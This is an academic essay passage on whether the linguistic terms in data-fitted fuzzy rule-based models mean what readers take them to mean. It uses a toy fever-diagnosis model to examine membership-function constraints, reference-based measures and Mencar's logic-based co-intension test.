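The ordinary sense of a word causes a different problem, which affects small models as well. A reader already has her own sense of "high", and it applies to the same patients as the model's. In the version of the fever model that an algorithm refitted to a clinic's records, 37.2°C is "high" to degree 0.67. She would have to remember this at every rule, and when she is tired she may fall back on her usual sense of the word. Similarly, "significant" has an exact definition in statistics, but many people still read it as "important". "Group" is safe in algebra partly because nobody is tempted to settle a question about axioms by thinking of a group of people.

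A defender of stipulation could avoid the interference by calling the terms T1, T2 and T3, but those names wouldn't help readers. A designer who prefers "high" to "T3" is relying on the meaning readers already know, which helps only if it is close to the function. This objection to stipulation is stronger than the complaint about effort. However, how much an old meaning interferes in practice is an empirical question, and trained readers of mathematics show that people can learn to set one aside.

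Many users never see the definitions of a model's terms. In their survey *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh compare an engineer tuning a neural network with a physician who wants the evidence for a diagnosis. They expect that the engineer will be happy to follow the calculations but the physician probably won't. They recommend translating a model's operations into sentences, pictures or diagrams, even for fuzzy systems, which still contain logical notation that users could be spared.

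Their survey includes some evidence from the third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge. Programs had to decide whether one text followed from another, and in an optional task they also had to justify the answer to an end user. The human judges criticised justifications that contained similarity scores, mathematical notation or jargon such as "hyponym". They also criticised empty phrases such as "there is a match", so ordinary words weren't enough to satisfy them. The judges assessed whether the justifications were understandable and correct, not whether a reader could use them to predict a program's next answer, so the result is better evidence of what people like to read than of what they learn from it.

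If designers follow this advice and hide the formulas, stipulating a definition won't help the user, because she can't adopt one she hasn't seen. She will read "high" in her own sense. The less of the calculation designers show, the more her understanding depends on whether the words, as she reads them, match it.

### Hüllermeier's dilemma

According to Hüllermeier's 2017 article, showing users the membership functions may overload them, but showing only words requires suitable labels, which are hard to assign to fuzzy sets fitted to data.

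Hüllermeier's 2015 article explains why suitable labels may not exist. People's ages don't form three clusters that correspond to "young", "middle-aged" and "old", so an algorithm that looks for structure in the data need not find those categories. A fitted partition therefore matches the real meaning of the words "at best by chance". The iris example shows that even a well-chosen label is useless to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

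*Automatic Extraction of Linguistic Description from Fuzzy Rule Base* (Simiński and Wnuk, 2024) describes software that illustrates the difficulty. The software turns fuzzy rules into English. For a bell-shaped fuzzy set, it compares the set's centre with the variable's average in the dataset. It then picks one of seven labels, from "micro" through "medium" to "giant", moving one label for each half of a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) between the two values.

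Suppose the centre of a set is 38.4°C. In a fever ward where the average temperature is 39°C and the standard deviation is 0.6°C, the set is one standard deviation below average, so its label is two steps below "medium", which is "tiny". At a general practice with an average of 37.6°C and a standard deviation of 0.8°C, the same set gets the label "huge". A reader who knew the sample could make sense of either word, but one who thought the label described the patient's temperature would be badly misled. (The printed formula subtracts the set's centre from the average. If the labels are numbered upwards from "micro", this exchanges "tiny" and "huge", so a minus sign in the wrong place could carry out the relabelling argument by accident.)

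The dilemma leaves out the option of showing the word and the numbers together, as in "high (partly from 38°C, fully from 39°C)". For the fever model this takes one line per term and would overload very few people. Hüllermeier could reply that accurate fitted models are rarely so small, and he asks who could understand one with hundreds of rules. His dilemma is serious for models of that size, but not for a model with four rules.

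He also uses medicine to challenge the idea that people understand rules but not formulas. Medical researchers like logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors, because each weight shows the direction and strength of one factor's influence, such as that of smoking on lung cancer. This is a good argument against treating rules as specially understandable, but a weaker one for numbers without words, since a doctor would learn nothing from the weight for smoking if the variable were named x7.

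Lipton trusts such weights less. He points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader could know exactly what "vaccinated" means and still misunderstand its weight. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people predict a model's output better when they can see its weights.

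Hüllermeier presents his 2015 article as a subjective position paper, and it contains no measurements of readers. He says that real evidence would require presenting a fuzzy model learned from data and inspecting it carefully, and that this almost never happens. The survey by Silva and her co-authors supports him on this point. They found that authors usually call a fuzzy model interpretable because it satisfies constraints at design time, without evaluating it from a human point of view.

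### How fuzzy researchers reply

Fuzzy systems researchers accept much of this criticism. Alonso and colleagues concede that algorithms optimized for accuracy often produce unintelligible models, much like neural networks. In *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, Stepin, Suffian and colleagues warn that linguistic terms without a semantic grounding may undermine a fuzzy system's explanations. These researchers disagree with the critics about whether careful design can solve the problem.

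One common remedy is to constrain the membership functions. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) divides explainability into a structural part, which calls for a small rule base, and a semantic part, which researchers often protect with such constraints. The most common constraint is distinguishability, which requires a variable's fuzzy sets to be distinct enough for each to take its own linguistic term. A training algorithm can enforce such constraints by penalising violations. In this line of work, explainability includes having sets that people can name, whereas by the standard in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, published a month earlier, a model can count as simulatable whether or not its terms mean anything to the reader.

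Requiring sets to be distinguishable addresses part of Hüllermeier's dilemma, because two sets that nearly coincide can't sensibly have different names. But it doesn't ensure that the names are right. When the programmer swapped "raised" and "high", the sets kept their shapes and positions, so they remained just as distinct.

Vilém Novák, a fuzzy logician at the University of Ostrava, makes the bolder claim that a well-developed theory already provides models that are interpretable and can be learned from data. His *A Note to Interpretable Fuzzy Models and Their Learning*, which cites Hüllermeier's 2015 article, gives four situations to demonstrate this. In *Modeling with words* (2008), he describes a programme for building mathematical models from expert knowledge expressed in natural language. This programme starts with words, as engineers did when they wrote fuzzy rules by hand.

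Novák, in *Evaluative linguistic expressions vs. fuzzy categories*, also distinguishes the verbal labels on a fuzzy rating scale from evaluative expressions, which include gradable adjectives and the hedges that modify them, such as "very small". A designer can treat a label on a rating scale as the name of a slot and move it at will. An evaluative expression already has a meaning in the language, which a theory can describe correctly or incorrectly before any algorithm processes the data. If the theory is right, an algorithm can learn which words to put in the rules without changing what the words mean. Even then, a particular nurse may use "very high" in a different sense from the one the theory describes, and only she can say whether she does.

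## Which parts of meaning can be stated mathematically

A nurse who has never seen the fever model's formulas still knows that a high temperature is above a raised one, that "at least raised" includes "high", and that no temperature is both clearly normal and clearly high. Other English speakers would agree, even if they disagreed about where "high" begins. These facts are about how the words relate to one another, so a designer can state them mathematically and have a computer check them.

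Bodenhofer and Bauer base their formal account of interpretability on this idea. They argue that almost everyone understands the qualitative meaning of "small", "medium" and "large" without knowing the fuzzy sets behind them, and that this understanding comes largely from elementary relationships between the words. The fuzzy sets should therefore preserve those relationships. Before their work, researchers mostly relied on rules of thumb about how membership functions should look and overlap.

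### From words to fuzzy sets

In their account, a linguistic variable has five parts: a name, a grammar that generates its terms, the set of those terms, a scale of possible values, and a mapping S that assigns a fuzzy set to each term. In the fever model, S("high") is the line that climbs from 38°C to 39°C. The designer chooses relations R that hold between terms and gives each one a counterpart Q that can hold between fuzzy sets. The variable is interpretable relative to these choices if, for every R and all terms t₁ to tₙ:

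R(t₁, …, tₙ) implies Q(S(t₁), …, S(tₙ))

For example, "raised" comes before "high", so the fuzzy set for "raised" must lie below the one for "high", with "below" defined by Q. If the relations hold to a degree, the definition requires Q to hold at least as strongly as R.

Bodenhofer and Bauer's first example has nine terms: "small", "medium" and "large", each alone or after "at least" or "at most". They use two relations between these terms, order and inclusion. One term includes another if it is more general. Inclusion corresponds to the subset relation between fuzzy sets, where A ⊆ B if A(x) ≤ B(x) at every value x.

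Order is harder to define because neighbouring fuzzy sets overlap. At 38.5°C, a temperature is "raised" and "high" to the same degree. Bodenhofer and Bauer therefore define the order through two operators, ATL for "at least" and ATM for "at most":

- ATL(A)(x) = sup {A(y) : y ≤ x}
- ATM(A)(x) = sup {A(y) : y ≥ x}

Here "sup" is the least upper bound. In the fever model, it is the highest degree that A reaches at or below x for "at least A", and at or above x for "at most A". "At least raised" increases from 0 at 37°C to 1 at 38°C and stays at 1, although "raised" falls back to 0 at 39°C. "At most raised" is 1 up to 38°C and falls to 0 at 39°C.

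A fuzzy set A then comes before B, written A ≤ B, if ATL(B) ⊆ ATL(A) and ATM(A) ⊆ ATM(B). For "raised" and "high", this means that any temperature is "at least raised" to no lower a degree than it is "at least high", and "at most high" to no lower a degree than it is "at most raised", which agrees with how people use the words.

The first theorem assumes that every fuzzy set is normalised, meaning that it reaches degree 1 somewhere, and that the designer computes "at least" and "at most" with the two operators. The nine-term variable is then interpretable if and only if S("small") ≤ S("medium") ≤ S("large"). The designer therefore only has to put these three sets in order, and the required relations among the other phrases follow.

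This is a weak test because the definition requires the fuzzy sets to have every relation that the words have, but lets them have others too. Bodenhofer and Bauer note that "small", "medium" and "large" could all share one fuzzy set and still pass, because every set satisfies A ≤ A. The sets for "small" and "large" would then include each other, although no speaker would say that everything large is small.

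### Adding "and" and "or"

To rule out such cases, Bodenhofer and Bauer add "and", "or", "empty" and "anything" to the vocabulary, which brings it to 173 expressions. They can then state that two terms exclude each other by requiring that "empty" include "small and at least medium", and that the terms leave no gaps by requiring that "at most medium or large" include "anything". Requiring that "small" include "at most small" makes "small" the lowest term.

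For the connecting words they use the Łukasiewicz operators, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If two terms have degrees u and v, "and" gives max(u + v − 1, 0) and "or" gives min(u + v, 1). Their second theorem says that, with normalised sets, the larger variable is interpretable if and only if three conditions hold together:

1. S("small") ≤ S("medium") ≤ S("large").
2. Each of these three sets is convex, so a value between two others never has a lower degree than both of them.
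3. At every value, the degrees of "small", "medium" and "large" sum to 1.

Three identical sets now fail, since each would need a degree of 1/3 everywhere and none would reach 1.

Engineers already recommended all three conditions as common sense, but the theorem derives them from requirements on the words, which is a better reason for adopting them. However, the requirement that degrees sum to 1 also depends on the choice of operators. In the fever model, "normal" and "raised" each have degree 0.5 at 37.5°C. With the Łukasiewicz "and", this temperature is "normal and raised" to degree 0, which satisfies the exclusion requirement, but with Zadeh's minimum the degree would be 0.5.

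If "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum, the same requirements allow only sets with sharp edges. At every value, exclusion forces all but one of the terms to degree 0, and the ban on gaps forces the remaining one to degree 1. So the words alone don't require degrees that sum to 1. The theorem can't show whether people think of 37.5°C as partly both normal and raised, or as not both at all.

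A third result describes every partition that meets the conditions when the scale consists of real numbers and the membership functions are continuous. The designer picks four values, a < b ≤ c < d, and the shape of two transitions. The transition from "small" to "medium" runs from a to b, and the transition from "medium" to "large" runs from c to d. An algorithm that tunes only these four values, instead of the twelve needed for three independent trapezoids, has a much smaller space to search and can't put the terms out of order.

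### Moving the whole scale

The fever model meets all three conditions. Its four values are 37, 38, 38 and 39, and its transitions are straight lines.

The clinic's refitted "high" rises from degree 0 at 36.8°C to degree 1 at 37.4°C. If "normal" and "raised" kept their old functions, "raised" would still peak at 38°C, above the point where "high" becomes fully true. At 37.4°C, "at least high" would then have degree 1 but "at least raised" only 0.4, which violates the order condition. A program that checked the conditions would reject this tuning, and the check requires no medical information.

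Suppose instead that a programmer moves all three sets up by 2°C. The four values become 39, 40, 40 and 41, and the rules stay the same:

| Temperature | Original term (degree 1) | Original diagnosis | Shifted term (degree 1) | Shifted diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | Normal | Healthy | Normal | Healthy |
| 38°C | Raised | Cold | Normal | Healthy |
| 39°C | High | Flu | Normal | Healthy |
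| 40°C | High | Flu | Raised | Cold |
| 41°C | High | Flu | High | Flu |

The shifted model is dangerous because it counts a patient at 39°C as fully "normal" and therefore healthy. Yet it passes every test that the original passes: the terms are still in order, the sets are still convex, and the degrees still sum to 1. Shifts of other sizes would also pass, as would stretching the scale, because the third result requires only that the four values be in the right order.

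Conditions of this kind therefore guarantee inferences from one phrase to another. A reader can replace "normal or raised" with "at most raised", and Bodenhofer and Bauer point out that software could simplify long rules the same way without checking the fuzzy sets. But the conditions don't guarantee any inference from a thermometer reading, and nearly everything a nurse wants to know about the fever model depends on such inferences.

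The conditions can also require something false if the vocabulary is too small. A patient at 33°C is dangerously cold, but in the fever model this temperature is "normal" to degree 1. The designer can't correct that without breaking a condition, because every temperature has to belong to some term and "normal" is the lowest one. Adding a fourth term, "low", would solve the problem, but a person has to notice that it is missing, because checking the conditions won't reveal the gap.

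### Constraints as claims about concepts

Researchers have proposed many other constraints on fuzzy sets. Alonso and colleagues explain the common ones by what they assume about the concepts that the terms express:

| Constraint | What the fuzzy sets must do | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | Each set reaches degree 1 somewhere | Every concept has at least one perfect example |
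| Continuity | Degrees change without jumps | Concepts come from perception, and stimuli usually vary continuously |
| Convexity | A value between two others never has a lower degree than both | If two values have a property, so does anything between them |
| Distinguishability | The sets of one variable don't overlap too much | Different words express clearly different concepts |
| Coverage | Every value belongs to some set to at least a chosen degree | Every value has some quality that the vocabulary can express |
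| Prototypes at special values | Some sets reach degree 1 at values with a special meaning | Some words have fixed points of reference, such as the freezing point of water |

On this reading, each constraint is a claim that could be wrong for a particular word. Convexity suits "high" but not "dangerous", since 33°C and 41°C are both dangerous body temperatures and 37°C isn't. Continuity suits "hot" better than it suits the legal term "adult", which in many countries starts to apply on a person's eighteenth birthday. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on all the constraints and that some depend on the application. Model builders therefore need a reason other than a constraint's popularity to think that it fits their words.

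Some constraints also conflict. Sets that lie far apart are easy to distinguish but leave gaps between them, which violates coverage. Designers often compromise by letting neighbouring sets cross at a membership degree of 0.5, as the sets in the fever model do at 37.5°C and 38.5°C.

Unlike the other constraints, requiring prototypes at special values ties a word to a particular point on the scale. Alonso and colleagues mention typical human body temperature as one such value. In the fever model, this constraint would detect a downward shift of the sets but not the upward one. If the programmer moved the sets down by 2°C, 37°C would become fully "high" and the model would violate the constraint. After the upward shift, 37°C is still fully "normal", because that set has degree 1 at every temperature up to 39°C. To detect the upward shift, the designer needs a second fixed point, such as a requirement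 that 39°C be fully "high". That requirement comes from medicine or from how people use the word, so it can't be derived from theorems about order and inclusion.

### Comparing the sets with a reference

A designer can go further and fix whole membership functions in advance. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, distinguish absolute measures of a partition's meaning, such as coverage, from relative measures, which compare the partition with functions that a user has supplied or that people have already accepted. They present their own GM3M index, published in 2010, as the first relative measure.

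GM3M is the cube root of the product of three scores, for position, shape and area, so one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If a set scored 0.9 for shape, 0.9 for area and 0.1 for position, the ordinary average would be 0.63, but the geometric mean would be only 0.43. The upward shift in the fever model moves every set by two degrees without changing its shape, so it would lower the position score. A tuning algorithm can optimize the index alongside accuracy to favor models whose terms stay close to where they started. *Comparison and design of interpretable linguistic vs. scatter FRBSs* (Galende Hernández, Gacto and colleagues, 2014) extends the index to membership functions of any type, again to preserve the meaning of the labels.

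According to Gacto and colleagues, the reference can be a user's own definitions or the output of an automatic technique, possibly one guided by absolute measures. The shifted partition scores well on such measures, so it could itself become the reference.

Balázs and Kóczy, in *A Stochastic Model for Analyzing the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-off in Interpretable Fuzzy Systems*, insist that the reference for a term's meaning come from the user. They object that conventional methods fit the fuzzy sets first and label them afterwards, so different sets get the same word in different models and one set can get two different words. They argue that even a fixed vocabulary wouldn't be enough, because two people may mean different things by the same word. They propose using each term as the particular user does, which they call meaning preservation. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial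 Intelligence Models* describes this as having a common vocabulary with the user.

The designer interviews the user to find out what she means. Few people can draw a membership function, so the interviewer would use established techniques for eliciting degrees of membership. Modifiers save some work, because once the designer learns what the user means by "hot", "cold" and "very", a formula can produce "very hot" and "very cold". The formula cannot simply move every set up the temperature scale, since that might turn "hot" into "very hot" but would make "cold" warmer. Balázs and Kóczy also suggest the reverse, where the designer teaches the user what the model's terms mean.

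An interview would expose the shifted fever model, because the nurse would not call 39°C normal. But keeping to the terms from the interview restricts the algorithm that builds the model, and Balázs and Kóczy work out how this affects accuracy. They start with a finite set of models that use only the user's terms and meet the usual constraints. The algorithm may search anywhere within a distance r of these models. If the best model it finds is outside the set, the designer replaces it with the nearest model in the set.

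Suppose the nurse's "high" rises between 37.5°C and 38.5°C, but a set that rises between 36.8°C and 37.4°C fits the clinic's records better. With a large r, the algorithm can build its rules around the better-fitting set. The designer then has to replace that set with "high" or another of the nurse's terms, and the rules no longer suit the sets. With r at zero, the algorithm can use only her terms and searches for the best rules that use them.

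Balázs and Kóczy prove that, up to a certain size of r, a wider search produces a model that is, on average, more accurate before the replacement and less accurate after it. A designer who wants the nurse's vocabulary in the final model should therefore impose it from the start. The proof depends on assumptions that they call intuitive. One is that changing the parameters of two equally accurate models in the same way leaves them equally accurate on average, which need not be true of real data. The theorem also doesn't quantify the difference in accuracy, so it is compatible with Bodenhofer and Bauer's view that interpretability need not cause a painful loss of accuracy.

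This paper shows that a designer could build a model around one person's meanings. It includes no interviews with users and does not show that the person would then understand the model better.

### Starting from the world

Cat Ho Nguyen and Jose Alonso proposed a different standard, based on the world instead of the user, in *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems*. Nguyen and Nguyen (2017) develop it in more detail in *On the Real-World-Semantics Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Based Systems*. They borrow from Alfred Tarski's work in logic, where one theory is interpretable in another if we can translate its theorems into the other theory and prove them there. In their version, a formal theory is interpretable if some mapping from a part of the world to the theory preserves the essential properties of that part. For example, the theory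 of real numbers is interpretable because its axioms match how the lengths of line segments behave.

Nguyen and Nguyen require the mapping from a variable's words to fuzzy sets to preserve order and generality. "Old" is more general than "very old", so its fuzzy set should in some sense contain the one for "very old". An ordinary partition, in which the degrees of membership sum to 1, has trouble with this. If we add "very high" to the fever model as a fourth term, "high" must fall to 0 wherever "very high" reaches 1. A temperature of 41°C could then be "very high" without being "high" at all, although in English anything very high is also high. Nguyen and Nguyen address this by arranging the fuzzy sets in layers, with general words on one level and more specific ones on others.

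They overstate their case when they write that the fuzzy set framework hasn't considered generality. Bodenhofer and Bauer's inclusion relation is a relation of generality. Their theorem about sums applies only to the three plain adjectives, so phrases such as "at least large" can overlap freely with those adjectives. A designer could treat "very high" as a modified form of "high" in the same way and keep the partition.

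Nguyen and Nguyen also apply their standard to rules. They take "if age is young, then running speed is fast" to mean that, in the world, speed falls as age increases. Under their standard, if a set of rules expresses such a steady increase or decrease, the method that computes with the rules must preserve it. They argue that methods that combine all the rules into one fuzzy relation, such as Mamdani's, can't do this in general, because such methods don't account for the order of the words and of their fuzzy sets. This adds to Bodenhofer and Bauer's theorems, which cover single variables but not combinations of rules.

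They conclude more broadly that fuzzy set theory as a whole lacks a proper connection to the world, while hedge algebras, which are algebraic models of the order among words and their modifiers, have one. This conclusion depends on the hypothesis that natural languages already represent the world properly. Their main evidence is that communities have survived by using these languages. Survival suggests that words fit the world well enough for daily life, but it is poor evidence about whether "high" begins at 38°C or 39°C, since people can get by with words that are vague or that their neighbours use a little differently.

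Despite their different philosophies, this definition and Bodenhofer and Bauer's both require a mapping to preserve chosen relations. They differ in where those relations come from. When the relations are order and generality, moving every set up by 2°C preserves them, so the shifted fever model passes again. But this definition also lets a designer count other facts as essential, such as that a body temperature of 39°C is usually a sign of illness. The shifted model would then fail because it classifies such patients as healthy.

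But someone would have to choose those facts. Nguyen and Nguyen concede that the structure to preserve is subjective, because it depends on what a human user observes. A designer who follows their approach still has to consult people, but would ask them more about fevers than about the word "high".

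## Testing learned fuzzy models against a logical reading

A nurse who reads the fever model's rules understands each word, but she also combines the words, draws conclusions from several rules together and predicts what the model will do with her patients. Bodenhofer and Bauer prove theorems about single variables and list intuitively correct inference as a separate question. To settle that question by interview, a researcher would have to ask the nurse what she concludes from the whole rule base.

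It would be hard to learn all this by interviewing users. Most nurses could say how well "high" fits 38.3°C, but few could say to what degree a patient at 38.55°C with a moderate cough has "a high temperature and a cough". With ten inputs, an interviewer would have to ask about tens of thousands of such combinations. Mencar and colleagues therefore look for properties that they expect any reader's understanding of the rules to have, rather than trying to extract a user's full meaning. The properties they choose are the basic laws of logic.

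Alonso and colleagues adopt this logical view because rules in words resemble logical propositions. They give three examples of laws that should then hold. Modus ponens lets us conclude B from A and "if A, then B". The distributive law lets us replace "(A and B) or (A and C)" with "A and (B or C)". De Morgan's laws let us replace "not (A or B)" with "(not A) and (not B)". They warn that a model may behave counter-intuitively if it breaks such laws.

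With this assumption, a computer can run the test without a user. If the laws of logic hold inside a model, rewriting its rules using those laws will not change its behaviour. If its behaviour does change, a reader who reasons logically from the original rules will be wrong about at least some cases.

### How the test works

Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009), in *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, describe the procedure for models that sort cases into classes. It has four steps:

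1. Treat each statement, such as "temperature is high", as a proposition that is either true or false, and each rule as a row in a truth table.
2. Simplify the table by the laws of logic.
3. Turn the simplified rows back into fuzzy rules.
4. Compare the classification accuracy of the new rules with that of the original ones.

The second step uses a variant of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which Edward McCluskey published in 1956. Engineers use the algorithm to design circuits with fewer components. It finds two rows that have the same conclusion and differ in only one condition, and merges them into one row without that condition. It repeats this until no more rows can be merged, then picks the smallest set of rows that still covers the whole table. The original algorithm works with conditions that are either true or false, so it needs some adaptation for a fuzzy rule base, where a variable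 such as temperature can have three terms.

The simplification does not use the fuzzy sets. The computer uses them again in the third step, to calculate degrees of membership when it classifies cases with the shorter rules.

If the two sets of rules have "similar performances", Mencar and colleagues conclude that the logical view applies to the classifier and call it interpretable. If the accuracies differ significantly, they conclude that the rules can't be read logically and that the linguistic labels may mean little.

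Anyone who runs the test has to decide how large a difference counts as significant. On 100 test cases, a fall from 92% to 89% is a difference of three patients and could easily be chance, but on 100,000 cases it would be a difference of 3,000 patients. A large rise in accuracy should also count as a failure, because it too shows that the two sets of rules behave differently.

### Merging the two flu rules

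In the fever model, flu follows from "high and present" and from "high and absent". The two rules differ only in the cough, so the algorithm merges them and leaves three rules:

1. If temperature is high, then flu.
2. If temperature is raised, then cold.
3. If temperature is normal, then healthy.

A logical reader would reach the same result unaided, but whether the fever model behaves like these three rules depends on its operators. If it multiplies degrees for "and" and takes the maximum across the rules for each class, then the patient at 38.55°C with a cough of severity 5 scores 0.45 for cold and 0.275 for flu, so the model's answer is cold. In the simplified model, the same patient scores 0.55 for flu, the full degree of "high", so the answer is flu.

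Other operators give different results. The simplified model's answer is flu in every row of the table, by 0.55 to 0.45, because its rules contain no "and" and each class has only one rule.

| "And" | How rules for one class combine | Support for flu | Support for cold | Original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.45 | Flu |
| Product | Maximum | 0.275 | 0.45 | Cold |
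| Product | Sum | 0.55 | 0.45 | Flu |
| Łukasiewicz | Sum, capped at 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Cold |

The merger relies on two laws, which we can write out as:

(high and present) or (high and absent) = high and (present or absent) = high

The first equality follows from the distributive law. The second needs the law of excluded middle, under which a cough is either present or absent, so "present or absent" is always true and adds nothing to "high".

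With the minimum and the maximum, the distributive law holds but the law of excluded middle fails. For this patient, "present or absent" has degree 0.5 instead of 1, which lowers the support for flu from 0.55 to 0.5. The diagnosis stays the same, for this patient and every other, because "present or absent" never falls below 0.5 and the support for cold is always below 0.5 when the temperature is above 38.5°C.

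Using the product with the maximum also breaks the law of excluded middle, and the error is larger because the model multiplies 0.55 by 0.5. With the Łukasiewicz operators, which Bodenhofer and Bauer use for their second theorem, excluded middle holds but the distributive law fails. Each flu rule gets 0.55 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.05, and together they reach 0.1.

Only using the product for "and" with the sum for "or" keeps both laws here. If h is the degree of "high" and p the degree of "present", the support for flu is hp + h(1 − p), which equals h for every patient, so the original and simplified models agree exactly.

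All four versions use the same sentences and fuzzy sets, so whether a reader can trust the words also depends on the operators. This makes it risky to blame the labels when a classifier fails. A nurse could accept every degree the fever model assigns to "high" and "present" and still expect flu where the product version predicts a cold.

### Other ways to fail

The product version fails partly because its rules have different lengths. Multiplication lowers the support of a two-condition rule whenever one of the conditions holds only partly, but "if temperature is raised, then cold" has only one condition, so its support is not lowered. If we also split the rules for "raised" and "normal" by cough, each of the six combinations has its own rule. Cold then gets 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, less than the 0.275 for flu, so the model's answer changes to flu. The six-rule version gives the same answer as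 the simplified model for every patient, because the cough now lowers the support of all three classes by the same factor.

Gersnoviez and Batunore (2021), in *Rule simplification method based on covering indexes for fuzzy classifiers*, report a similar pattern with a version of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm for fuzzy rules, which they use to merge many "atomic" rules into a few compound ones. With many atomic rules, the choice of operators may not affect the classification. After the merger, they write, its effect becomes visible in the boundaries between classes. A classifier's result in the logical test can therefore depend on whether its designer wrote one rule or two equivalent ones, a difference that a logical reader would ignore.

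Badly placed fuzzy sets can make a model fail the test under any of the four choices of operators. Suppose an algorithm tunes the cough terms so that "absent" falls to 0 at severity 4 and "present" only starts to rise at severity 6. For a patient at 39.5°C with a cough of severity 5, neither flu rule applies, so the original model gives no diagnosis, but the merged rule gives flu to degree 1. Here the test exposes a real fault in the vocabulary, because a reader would assume that the two words together cover every level of severity.

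### Classifiers that failed

The earliest applications were small demonstrations. *A Logic-Based Approach* gives two examples, one of a classifier that passes the test and one of a classifier that fails. In their other 2009 paper, Mencar and colleagues use a single example to show that the method can detect a lack of interpretability in a simple rule base. These examples show that the test can give either result, which is a minimum requirement.

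In 2011, Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing classifiers that different learning processes had produced from one well-known benchmark dataset. Some failed, even though they counted as interpretable by structural standards, such as the complexity of the rules and the properties of the fuzzy sets and partitions.

This is direct evidence that a fitted model can look tidy and still mislead someone who reads it logically. The classifiers all came from the same data, so the difference between those that passed and those that failed must lie in what the learning processes produced, not in the subject matter. We can't tell from one benchmark dataset how common such failures are among fuzzy models.

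Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011), in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, applied the test to classifiers that predict the prognosis of patients with immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a disease in which an antibody builds up in the kidneys and can slowly damage them. They built classifiers that were highly interpretable by structural measures and then assessed them for co-intension. They report that this assessment was based on meaning and also took the overall inference scheme into account, which a count of rules or conditions cannot do.

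The nephropathy study shows that the method works on a real clinical problem, but it doesn't show whether a kidney specialist would understand the classifiers that did well. Castiello and colleagues complain that researchers usually judge data-driven models by accuracy alone, without involving users, but their own test of meaning uses logic and accuracy and doesn't involve users either.

### Using the test during design

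A designer who knows that a classifier will face the test can account for it from the start. Cannone, Castiello and colleagues addressed design in *Data-driven design of fuzzy classification rules with semantic cointension* (2010), before the benchmark study appeared. The fuller 2011 method, by Mencar and colleagues, combines DCf, a program that extracts interpretable classification rules from data, with Espresso, a program that quickly minimises logical propositions.

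Speed matters because truth tables grow fast. If a classifier has ten inputs with three terms each and we treat every term as a separate proposition, a full table has 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm guarantees the smallest result but can take too long on large problems. Espresso, which also comes from circuit design, doesn't guarantee the smallest result but usually finds one nearly as small.

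Mencar and colleagues report that the method can produce classifiers that are accurate, simple enough to read, and highly interpretable in the sense of co-intension. This suggests that designers do not always have to choose between a model that predicts well and one whose rules obey logic.

But passing the original test means less for a model built this way. Simplifying a fully simplified rule base changes nothing, so the test would compare the rules with themselves. The same is true of any rule base that logic can't shorten. If the fever model's second rule led to "heatstroke" instead of flu, the two high-temperature rules would no longer merge, and the product version would pass however multiplication changed its diagnoses. Good accuracy is the informative result for a minimised model, because nothing guaranteed it.

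Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena (2011), in *Multi-objective design of highly interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension*, quantified the idea with the logical view index, which they used to measure comprehensibility. They combined this index with HILK (Highly Interpretable Linguistic Knowledge), an existing method for building readable fuzzy models, and NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals.

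An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate models, combines and alters them, and keeps the better ones for the next round. Here the goals were accuracy, readability and comprehensibility. One candidate may be the most accurate, another the shortest and a third the most faithful to logic, so usually no candidate is best on every goal. NSGA-II favours a candidate if no other is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The designer can then choose from a range of compromises.

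To test this, Cannone and colleagues chose the PIMA data, a benchmark for diagnosing diabetes, because doctors need to understand a diagnostic model. The study demonstrates the best practical argument for the logical view, which is that a computer can calculate an index for every candidate in an evolutionary search. There may be thousands of candidates, more than any doctor would agree to read.

A search that uses the index to reward agreement with logic may also favour rule bases that have nothing left to simplify, for the reason given above. Such rules are short, which makes them easier to read, but what the doctor takes their words to mean may be no closer to the model's definitions.

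HILK handles the words separately. An upgraded version, *HILK++*, selects the relevant inputs and uses the data to generate several strong fuzzy partitions for each, in which the membership degrees sum to 1 at every value. It then keeps the partition that best fits the distribution of the data. The resulting terms are orderly, but where "high" begins depends on the data.

### What later researchers took from it

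In their 2011 survey, Gacto and colleagues classify co-intension as a measure of a rule base's meaning and call it promising, but say that no measure of this kind was widely accepted yet. They use Zadeh's definition for models, which doesn't involve a reader, so someone who knew only that definition wouldn't know that the test concerns how people read the rules.

The main alternative that Alonso and colleagues describe is a comprehensibility index based on co-firing, where several rules apply to the same input. *Fingrams* draws such rules as a network, links those that apply together, and uses the picture to find redundancies and inconsistencies and to measure comprehensibility. For the patient at 38.55°C with the middling cough, three rules of the fever model fire at once, but only two rules of the simplified model do, so the co-firing approach would reasonably treat the simplified model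 as easier to follow. It wouldn't distinguish the minimum from the product, however, because the same rules fire under both. The logical test detects that difference if the test data include the right patients.

More recent work uses the simplification step for a different purpose. Jara, Gonzalez and Perez (2020), in *A preliminary study to apply the Quine McCluskey algorithm for fuzzy rule base minimization*, use the algorithm to make rule bases smaller. Gersnoviez and Batunore have a similar aim, and they rank each compound rule by how many atomic rules it covers, so that a user can tell general rules from special cases. In both papers the shorter rule base is an improvement on the original, whereas Mencar and colleagues use it as evidence about the original. Their use is more interesting, but it needs the extra assumption about readers.

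### Equal accuracy, different patients

Accuracy is an odd measure for the comparison in the last step. It measures how often the model diagnoses the illness correctly, not how well a reader can use the rules to predict the model's output. If the nurse expects the model to output flu and it outputs cold, she has misunderstood the model even if the patient has flu.

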